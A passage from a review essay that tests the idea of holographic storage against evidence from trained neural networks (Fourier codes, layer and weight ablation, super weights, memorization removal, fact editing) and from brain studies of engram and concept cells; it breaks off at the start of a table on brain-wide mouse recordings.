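*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about network weights without analysing training. If the output of certain kinds of network stays the same whenever a group acts on the input, for instance by rotating a picture, then the weights must be Fourier components for that group, apart from a linear transformation. The theorem requires technical conditions on the weights and applies only to networks that already have the symmetry.

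*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that such conditions matter. It studies one ReLU neuron trained without weight decay. If the neuron happens to start out responding to only one pair of numbers, training may silence it or leave it memorizing that pair. In both cases, its weights can end up spread equally over all frequencies, with a third of their strength on each when *p* = 7. This does not contradict the results for large networks, because one neuron could never learn the whole table. But it fits what Nanda and colleagues found: their networks never progressed from memorizing to generalizing without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights.

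### Numbers and months in language models

Language models learn to add without being trained on modular arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that these models also use waves to add. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, and fast waves give its remainders, such as whether it is odd or even.

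Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar code in three models with six to eight billion weights each. The code combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes a kind of helix. On the circle of period 10, for example, 37 is seven-tenths of the way round and 25 is halfway. Adding these fractions gives 1.2 turns, the same position as 0.2, so the last digit of the sum is 2.

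Researchers tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum and replacing its internal activity for the first number with a reconstruction of the activity for a different number. They then measured how much the model's score rose for the answer that the new number would give. Copying the full activity raised the score by 8.34. A helix using nine numbers per input raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activity varied most and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The helix did worse than those nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

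*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months with the same circles it uses for ordinary sums. The periods of these circles fit the decimal system, even though hours, days and months do not follow it. Changing the model's activity along the circles changed its answers about dates and times. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that single neurons in the same family of models respond to the last digit of a sum, or to whether it is even.

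Fourier components in a network's activity don't prove that the network computes with them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the representations of numbers in every language model they examined. They found the same peaks in a count of how often each number appears in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation no better than chance.

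Two units can have equally strong Fourier components with period 2 even if only one of them separates odd from even numbers. Suppose a unit holds 0, 1, 0, 1 for the numbers 0 to 3. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 separates odd from even. If it holds 0, 1, 2, 3 instead, the odd numbers still average 1 more than the even ones, so the component has the same strength, but no cut-off separates them. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number normally appears, the Fourier peaks remained but the useful, separable code disappeared. That code also depended on the architecture and the optimiser.

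Symmetry can also come from the data. Roughly speaking, how often two months appear near each other in text depends on how far apart they are, not on where they fall in the year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that this gives the months a Fourier code, which puts them on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models represent stars and other objects in the sky as points on a sphere.

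### Filters for photographs

Networks trained on photographs often develop filters that resemble Gabor functions, localized stripe patterns that also describe how many cells in the visual cortex respond. Marchetti and colleagues list networks that learned such filters while classifying pictures, predicting the next frame of a film, or finding features that change slowly over time. Because these tasks differ so much, the filters are more likely to result from the photographs and the restrictions on the networks than from any particular task.

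Bruno Olshausen and David Field isolated one such restriction in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996). Their program rebuilt small patches of photographs by adding up learned patterns, each multiplied by a number called its activity. Training penalized activity, as in the sparse autoencoders of the previous section. The learned patterns resembled Gabor functions with different positions, angles and widths.

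Without the penalty, the few patterns that best rebuild the patches look more like waves that fill the whole patch. This is the same effect of symmetry as before, because the statistics of photographs change little when a picture shifts sideways. The penalty favours local patterns because an edge in one corner can be described with only a few of them but needs many full-size waves. Both programs rebuild the same patches, so here too the function does not determine the code.

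Convolutional networks, commonly used for images, restrict the code further by design. They slide small filters across the image, and a filter a few pixels wide can't represent a wave as wide as the whole image. Like the receptive fields in Pribram's revised theory, a filter applied to one corner encodes nothing about the opposite corner.

### Grid cells

Each grid cell in a rat's brain fires at many places in a room, and those places form a triangular lattice. Grid cells probably help the rat track its position by adding up its movements, which is called path integration. A periodic code suits this task because a step of a given size and direction changes the phases by the same amount wherever it starts. Suppose an animal in a corridor records its position in metres only as remainders after division by 3 and by 4. At 7 metres it records 1 and 3. A step of 2 metres adds 2 to each, wrapping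 around at 3 and 4, which gives 0 and 1, the code for 9 metres. Together the two remainders distinguish 12 positions.

In 2018 and 2019 several groups found grid-like units in networks trained to navigate, which seemed to show that path integration is enough to produce them. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They trained many networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position without developing grid cells. Grids appeared reliably only when the designers trained the network to output the activity of artificial "place cells" instead of coordinates, with each cell excited by positions near its centre and inhibited by positions a little further away. The designers also had to choose suitable widths for these regions, and the widths largely determined the spacing of the grid.

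Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicts these failures. If the place cells cover the room evenly, shifting the room changes little, so the best hidden code consists of waves. The ring of inhibition favours waves of one length. Requiring activity to be positive then favours sums of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which form a triangular lattice. Both sides can accept that tracking position alone is not enough, but they disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or settings that researchers adjusted until grids appeared.

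Other work has tried to derive the grids without depending on one trained network. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) obtains them by requiring that each movement have the same effect on the code everywhere, along with some biological limits on activity. A review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), concludes that grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration, but that cells with several randomly placed fields are better for encoding position alone. It also warns that what researchers see in a trained network may result from any of the choices in architecture, training or regularization. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks for non-spatial tasks, which makes grid-like units weaker evidence of what a network is for.

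### Computing with waves and storing memories in them

The addition networks come closest to a hologram. Each frequency carries some information about every sum, and losing some frequencies can leave a weaker version of the whole. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the Pizza network's circles, the network got 33% of all sums right, and with three circles it got 91%. In other periodic codes, losing a component can leave several separate possibilities rather than a blurred version of the right answer. For example, an animal that lost the remainder after division by 4 would know only that it was at 0, 3, 6 or 9 metres.

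But the Pizza network retains a weaker version of one rule that produces all the sums, whereas a holographic memory has to keep unrelated items, such as the pictures on a plate. Nanda's network stored separate items early in training, when it had memorized its pairs but was not yet using its five frequencies. As the Fourier code took over, weight decay removed the memorized pairs.

Memana's memorizing neuron responds to its one stored pair through the two input weights for those numbers, and removing those weights deletes the memory. The neuron has a weight for each number and none for each frequency. Its stored pair spreads over every frequency under a Fourier transform, as any single click does, so this spread doesn't make the neuron a better candidate for holographic memory.

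In the addition networks, waves of different frequencies interfere, reinforcing one another at the right answer and cancelling elsewhere. The network computes this pattern anew for each calculation and doesn't store it in the weights, whereas a hologram records its interference pattern. Plate's Holographic Reduced Representations link arbitrary items much as a hologram does, but only because Plate built in the operation that links them.

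The experiments are evidence that trained networks use waves to compute with periodic quantities, and Barron's theorem supports using waves to describe a target function. Neither shows that training makes networks store memories as interference patterns. One test would be to shuffle the answers in the addition table at random before training. The shuffled table would have no shift symmetry, so the symmetry explanation predicts that the sparse Fourier code would disappear. A holographic memory could store the shuffled table as easily as the original.

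## What damage to trained networks shows about where knowledge is stored

A language model resembles a holographic plate more closely than a network that adds numbers does, because it memorizes many separate facts and some whole passages of text. It is also easier to study than an injured brain, because researchers can remove any part precisely, test the model on thousands of questions, and put the part back.

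### What each kind of storage predicts

Suppose a network has learned 1,000 facts and loses a random tenth of its weights. If each fact has its own weight, about 100 facts disappear and the rest stay intact. If the storage is holographic, every fact's signal gets about a tenth weaker and a little noisier, whichever tenth is missing. The network may still recall all 1,000 facts, since the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones. Under heavier damage, many facts should fail at about the same time.

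A network can also have a part that stores none of the facts but is needed to recall all of them. Similarly, a hologram shows no picture when its laser is off, although the laser stores none of the picture. So if removing a part destroys recall of every fact, that part may store the facts or may only be needed to retrieve them.

Researchers test these predictions in three main ways. Ablation sets a unit, weight or layer to zero to see what the network loses. Pruning removes many of the parts that seem to matter least, usually to make a model smaller and faster. Weight editing changes the weights to alter one fact or behaviour.

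A network may keep working after damage because it has a spare copy of the missing part, or because that part did nothing. Removing parts in combination helps tell these apart. If either of two units can supply an answer alone, removing one does no harm but removing both deletes the answer. Removing an unused unit does no harm in any combination. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, removing two units could do more harm than the two single removals added together. That suggests spare copies, but the same result can occur without them if each removal weakens the right answer a little and only the second drops it behind a wrong one.

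### Removing units and weights

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained some image networks on correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing each picture. When they silenced more and more units in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after far fewer units were silenced. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood damage better than the five that did worst.

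These networks were therefore most robust when they had learned a general rule and least robust when they had to store unrelated items, as a holographic memory must. Spare capacity may explain the difference, since memorizing uses more of a network. The Associative Net also needed spare capacity to survive damage.

Some of the networks were trained with dropout. Of these, the ones trained on shuffled labels withstood the loss of about as many units as dropout had turned off at each training step, but failed quickly once more were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggested that a network can become robust to dropout by making just enough copies of what it stores.

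They also found that units responding mainly to one class of picture mattered no more to overall performance than other units. But an overall score can hide the loss of a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that most units mattered mainly to a subset of classes. As a comparison, the experimenters rotated a layer's activity at random, removed one of the new directions, and rotated the activity back. Removing a real unit concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing a random direction did. Losing a unit therefore weakened some classes more than others, whereas in a hologram it would weaken them all equally.

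Large language models can lose many of their weights. Jaiswal and colleagues removed 30% to 50% of the weights from trained transformers without retraining them, and performance collapsed only beyond a certain point (cited in Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). This is weak evidence for holographic storage because the experimenters removed the smallest weights, not random ones. If four weights are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.1, the two smallest are half of the weights but only about 1% of the total magnitude. Other methods are selective too. Wanda, introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, chooses weights by both their size and the activity that passes through them.

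Even selective pruning can damage one ability more than another. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After pruning, a model could reach the right answer but then get stuck in a loop without committing to it.

### Removing whole layers

Transformers can often keep working without an entire layer, largely because each layer adds its result to a running total. If one layer is missing, the next still receives everything that the earlier layers contributed. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that image networks with this design also keep working after losing a layer, while those without it do not. In the transformer they tested, only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about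 the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when neighbouring layers were missing or swapped.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers that changed the residual stream (the running total of layer outputs) least, then briefly retrained the model. Llama-2 models kept most of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, until about half of their layers were gone, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral-7B and about 20% for the Qwen models.

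The retrained models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly with each layer removed, with no such jump. Gradual damage can produce both results. Suppose the right option in a multiple-choice question starts with a probability of 70%, against 10% for each of the other three. If damage lowers it to 50% and then to 30%, the model becomes less certain but still chooses the right option. Its accuracy falls only when another option becomes more likely.

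Other tasks did not show this hologram-like pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-70B got worse as soon as it lost any layers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models and found that removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming but left summaries about as good. To check whether the models could still calculate, the researchers asked for the answers to 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token. Llama-3.1-8B got far fewer right without certain middle layers, so mistakes made over the course of a long answer were not the only problem.

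The Llama model solved 79.3% of the GSM8K problems when intact and 0.9% after Shrestha and colleagues removed several of its layers. Retraining it on the intact model's own solutions only partly reversed the loss, raising the score to at most 51.5%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing more than a very few layers also stops reasoning models from benefiting from longer reasoning.

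The effect of damage depends on its location. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could find the value that belongs to a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one made almost no difference. Mathematics depended more on middle and deep layers. In one deep layer of Qwen3-8B, which has 32 attention heads, silencing a single head lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K by about 60 percentage points for certain heads, but by little or nothing for most of the others.

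Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, removing layers in pairs. In each model, removing any one of three to five pairs, usually the first ones, more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two pairs that were close together did more harm than the two separate removals combined, so it was generally better to spread a large cut over the network. In a hologram, it would make no difference whether the missing pieces were next to each other.

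Su and colleagues then replaced each missing block with a single matrix fitted to imitate it. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 28 layers and a perplexity of 26.5. Removing 12 layers raised its perplexity to 229 without the matrices and to 76 with them, using the best choice of layers in each case. With the matrices, it was best to remove most of the 12 layers as one block, because one matrix could make up for much of what neighbouring layers did together.

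These experiments are better evidence about which computations happen in which layers than about where facts are stored. A layer can be essential because it holds facts or because it turns the input into a form later layers can use.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero can ruin a model with billions of weights. Perplexity rises about a thousandfold, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They called such weights super weights, and Llama-7B has one. According to Apple, where the research took place, removing thousands of other unusually large weights did only slight damage, even though some were larger than the super weight.

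Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models. Their accuracy test used four-option school science questions, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
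| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Zeroing the two largest weights in the same kind of layer had no observed effect in five other models. Those models could still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues find them by looking for spikes in activity rather than for the largest weights.

A super weight is probably a bottleneck rather than a store of facts. According to Apple, it produces one very large activity value early in the network, which the running total carries through all the later layers. This value makes very common words such as "the" less likely, and without it the network favors them over words that carry meaning. The results for OLMo-7B fit this explanation. After losing two weights, it predicted ordinary text little better than chance, yet it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, which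 means much of its knowledge must have survived. The accuracy of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B fell to the level of guessing, which could mean either that they had lost the knowledge or that they could no longer use it.

Even so, a model with a super weight is not a hologram as a whole, because without that weight, all the others together can't produce a blurred version of what the model did before. Tests that remove weights at random could easily miss this weakness, since removing a tenth of the weights would leave a lone super weight in place nine times out of ten.

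Some newer models seem less vulnerable. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that a very small number of experts are crucial to such models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for single essential weights in four models. Three still wrote coherent text after losing every candidate weight, but Qwen3-MoE did not. Wesel suspects that training that spreads work evenly among experts keeps any one weight from becoming essential, but has not tested this.

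### Memorized text

Language models can recite some of their training text word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove this ability without harming others. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction. (A direction here is a pattern of changes to many weights at once.)

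Suppose the loss on each of 100 texts has a curvature of 1 along weight direction A, while along direction B the curvature is 20 for one memorized text and zero for the others. The average curvature is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature therefore removes B, which strongly affects the loss on one text, and keeps A, which slightly affects the loss on all of them.

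Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B. Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of the test passages from its training data exactly, and afterwards only 3.4%. Its perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
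| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city.

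They also edited an image network trained on pictures of which one in ten had the wrong label. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong label it had memorized for 81.6% of the mislabeled pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures improved.

Removing any large part of a hologram would weaken everything stored in it, so this selective damage would not be possible in one. But each of these directions involves many weights, so the storage is not local either, and Merullo and colleagues still consider memorization "likely highly distributed". As with features in superposition, knowledge can be spread over many weights and still be separable by direction. The edit removed many directions together, so the experiment does not show that every passage has its own direction.

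How easily a memorized text can be separated from a network's other knowledge also depends on the text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained one model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others that they repeated 128 times each. For a second model, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two existing methods to find and silence the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's other predictions more than removing the random strings did. To reproduce an ordinary story, a network can reuse the parts that handle grammar and common words, but those parts help little with a random string. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not settle on the solution that keeps memorized and general knowledge separate.

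### Locating and editing facts

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The experimenter adds noise to the representation of "Space Needle", which makes the model answer incorrectly. The experimenter then reruns the model on the noisy input many times, each time restoring the original activity at one place in the network. If this brings back "Seattle", that place carries information the answer depends on. These places were often in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

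The same group's editing method, ROME, changes a fact by adjusting one table of weights. It treats the table as a matrix memory of the kind Kohonen described in 1972, with the subject as the key. In the earlier example, the weights (8, 4) returned 6 for the key (1, 1) and 2 for the key (1, −1). Adding 4 × (1, 1) to the weights gives (12, 8). The first key now returns (12 + 8)/2 = 10, and the second still returns (12 − 8)/2 = 2. The edit changed both weights but only one stored item, so being able to edit a single fact doesn't prove that the fact has its own weights.

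If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best at that location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where editing worked best. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, could change facts by editing layers 4 to 9 even when tracing located those facts in other layers. The result held for several models, sets of facts, and methods of tracing and editing.

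Editing one layer can change an answer that normally depends on another, because the layers add to a running total. Suppose layer 12 normally adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" would change the answer even though layer 12 still adds 3 to "Seattle". Causal tracing measures where information flows when the model answers, and editing measures where a new signal can override that answer, so neither identifies the only place where a fact is stored.

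A weight's importance is also a poor guide to whether training it will help the model learn. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they had ranked as most important in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

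Subramanian and colleagues describe later work, from 2025, in which Yihong Liu, Hinrich Schütze and others found groups of neurons that matter for a particular relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. Each relation depended on many neurons, some neurons served several relations, and switching off the neurons for one relation could damage others. This fits distributed storage but not holographic storage, because the damage depended on which neurons were switched off.

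### Choosing where knowledge goes

Experimenters can also decide in advance where a network should store something. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the error signals in backpropagation by a mask that depends on the training example. If the mask is 1 in one region of the network and 0 everywhere else, only that region learns from the example. A designer could confine everything the network learns from medical texts to one group of neurons.

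Ghosal and colleagues trained a model so that repeated stories changed only one group of neurons, the "story neurons", and all other text changed only the rest. The model learned less well than usual, partly because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the story neurons after training also made its predictions worse, because the other neurons had learned to work alongside them. For example, if the target is 3 and a story neuron already supplies 1, the others learn to supply only 2, which is wrong once the story neuron is gone.

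Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets every text train the shared neurons. In one experiment, 70% of the neurons in certain layers were shared and 30% were sinks. Each text had its own fixed set of about a third of the sinks, which were switched on whenever it appeared. Between repetitions of a story, training on other texts tends to overwrite its details in the shared neurons. The story's sinks are off for most other texts, so they keep those details. Because any given sink is usually off, the shared neurons also learn to work without it.

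Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, then removed all the sinks. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories much better than new ones, and removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. The method needs labels that identify repeated texts. It still worked when about 10% of the labels were wrong, but much less well when 50% were.

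A network can therefore predict text while mixing memorized passages with its general knowledge less than it would under ordinary training. There were far fewer sinks than texts, though, so each sink was used for many passages. The designers chose which group of neurons would hold the memorized text, but storage within that group was still distributed.

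## Where memories have been found in brains

Lashley could remove part of a rat's cortex, but he couldn't tell which of the removed cells were involved in the habit the rat had learned. Since 2012, neuroscientists have been able to mark the cells that were active while a mouse learned something, and later switch those cells on or off. This lets them investigate in brains some of the questions that researchers study in artificial neural networks by ablation.

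### Engram cells

When a neuron has just been very active, it switches on a gene called c-Fos. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice in which the same genetic switch also started production of channelrhodopsin, a protein that makes a neuron fire under blue light. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, blocked this production. They took the mice off the drug for a day or two, so that cells active during that time became sensitive to light, and then put them back on it.

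The experiment targeted the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events. Only 2–4% of the dentate gyrus's main cells are active in any given place. The mice were taken off the drug and given electric shocks in one chamber. Back on the drug, they were put in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened to them, and an optical fibre shone light on the marked cells. Mice freeze when frightened, and these froze about 15% of the time with the light on and much less with it off. Stimulating both sides of the brain raised the figure to about 35%, almost as high as in the chamber where they had been shocked.

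Mice that had explored the first chamber without a shock had about as many marked cells, but light did not make them freeze. In another group, Liu and colleagues marked the cells that were active in a harmless third chamber and then shocked the mice elsewhere. Light on those cells did not cause freezing either. If most cells took part in every memory, nearly the same cells would have been active in the harmless chamber and during the shock, and stimulating the marked cells should have revived the memory of the shock.

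The two sets overlapped as much as chance predicts. If each place activates a random 3% of cells, 3% of one place's cells will also belong to any other given place, and a mouse that knows 100 places will use each cell for three of them on average. A brain that reserved each cell for one place would show less overlap. Some of the overlap could come from cells that the mice used in their home cages while off the drug. The Associative Net also worked best with small, random, overlapping groups.

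Triggering a memory from certain cells does not prove that the memory is stored there, just as editing one layer of a language model can change an answer that another layer normally supplies. Liu and colleagues pointed out that other parts of the hippocampus alone might be able to trigger the same fear. Later experiments, which *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reviews, found that silencing the marked cells during recall weakened the fear. Stimulating such cells also brought back memories from infancy that adult mice seemed to have forgotten, so a memory an animal can't recall may still be in its brain. Neuroscientists call the marked cells engram cells, though *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* calls it a tacit belief that engrams have been found.

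### One memory in many regions

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, looked for one fear memory in 247 regions of the mouse brain. They counted active cells in mice that stayed in their home cages, mice that received shocks in a chamber, and mice that returned to the chamber a day later. A region scored highly if training activated many more cells than the home cage did and recall activated about as many as training. By this measure, 117 regions probably held part of the memory. In a second test, they marked the cells active in training and found that recall activated the same cells more often than chance in 88 regions. The two lists agreed on about 60% of the regions.

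Roy and colleagues then stimulated marked cells in twelve regions. In nine of them, including parts of the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus and brainstem, this made the mice freeze in a harmless chamber. It did not cause freezing in the primary visual cortex, in the area that handles touch from the whiskers, or in one part of the thalamus. Stimulating randomly chosen cells in the newly identified regions had no such effect.

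The researchers also used a drug to activate marked cells in several brain regions of the same mouse. Mice froze more when the drug activated cells in the amygdala as well as one part of the hippocampus. Activating cells in part of the thalamus too increased freezing again, to about the level of natural recall. Adding a fourth region made no further difference.

This resembles a hologram in that stimulating one region seems to bring back a weak version of the memory, and stimulating more regions a stronger one. But freezing doesn't show whether the mouse recalls the chamber, the shock or only the fear, so each of the nine regions could trigger it while storing something different. The regions are also connected. When Roy and colleagues stimulated the hippocampal cells, activity rose in the amygdala and several other regions. Stimulating one region may therefore have activated the others,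 whereas a piece of a hologram shows the scene without help from the other pieces.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow several memories at once and test each region with its connections blocked. According to *A SMARTTR workflow for multi-ensemble atlas mapping and brain-wide network analysis*, nearly all brain-wide maps have followed a single group of cells. These maps are therefore good evidence that one memory involves many regions, but they can't show how many memories share a region.

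Later work suggests that the parts are not interchangeable. *Distributed neuronal ensembles support episodic-like memory retrieval* mapped mice's memory of which object had been where, and in which surroundings. Recall needed the regions the experimenters chose to test, especially the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain. In 2026 Pouget, Morier and colleagues divided a fear-learning session into periods, such as when a particular stimulus was present. Their paper from ESPCI Paris, *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, reports that cells recruited during certain periods were enough to drive the memory.

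### Losing half the synapses

Marked cells show which neurons take part in a memory, but distributed storage concerns synapses. *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026) reports that mice in artificial hibernation lost synapses throughout the hippocampus but kept their memories, and that the hippocampal activity associated with those memories stayed intact. The mice lost more than half of all synapses in the hippocampus, and firing rates fell by roughly 70%, according to *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) from WPI-IIIS, a sleep research institute in Japan that took part in the experiment.

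The synapse losses were not random, which makes the result weaker evidence for holographic storage than it first appears. Large synapses disappeared as readily as small ones, but synapses tended to survive if they shared a sending terminal that contacted several receiving cells or branches, or if they belonged to tight clusters within the engram. WPI-IIIS suggests that long-term memory may need only particular clusters of synapses, much as some language models can lose half their weights if the right half remains.

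How learning changes these connections is still in dispute. If the brain worked like an Associative Net, cells that are active together should end up connected. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) reconstructed the wiring between two hippocampal areas with an electron microscope and found that cells active during learning were not much more likely to connect with one another than with other cells. Instead, they had gained connections through terminals with several contacts, whether or not the receiving cells had been active. But *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* cites imaging of the same pathway in living mice, which showed that future engram cells were already more connected to one another than to other cells and that learning added more of these connections. Neither result involves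 stored waves or establishes how many memories a single synapse serves.

### Concept cells

Doctors implant electrodes in the brains of some patients with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, which also lets researchers record single human neurons. Many of these electrodes are in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes a neuron in this region, reported by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues in 2005, that fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. Other neurons responded to a person's written and spoken name as well as to pictures. Researchers call such neurons concept cells.

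Neurons that respond to one specific thing are not rare. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name. Many of the silent units might have responded to a picture that was not shown.

A code in which most cells take part in every concept can't produce cells that respond to only a few concepts. A code with one cell per concept doesn't fit the recordings either, because researchers would almost never find those cells. In 2006 Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that the human medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons and that fewer than two million of them respond to any given thing. Suppose an electrode samples 100 neurons while a patient looks at pictures of 80 different things. If each thing had a single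 cell, the chance of finding any of those 80 cells would be about 1 in 125,000.

Two million cells per concept is far more than Feldman's 3 to 100, but it is only 0.2% of the total. If a person can recognize 10,000 things, an average cell would respond to up to 20 of them. This fits reports of cells that respond to more than one concept. The Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, and a neuron for Oprah Winfrey also fired, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg.

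These extra responses could also occur because a patient who sees Kudrow thinks of Aniston. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. When the task required a comparison with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of the neurons also responded to other pictures, but only after a delay. *An extension of the localist representation theory* uses the selectivity of concept cells to defend the older idea of "grandmother cells", each dedicated to one person or object. It cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his name, but to nothing else in the test. A test with under a hundred items can't settle whether a cell is dedicated to one thing, since a cell that serves 20 of 10,000 things would usually respond to no more than one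 of the items tested.

*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* proposes that each concept has a group of cells. A face activates some cells in the group and a name activates others. Connections within the group then activate the rest. Hopfield's network completes patterns in the same way.

### Recordings across the whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded far more of the mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The recordings covered 279 brain areas and yielded 621,733 units, and 75,708 of those units were clearly single neurons. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mice received a drop of water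 for a correct turn and heard a burst of noise after a mistake.

| Signal | How widespread it was |
|---|---|
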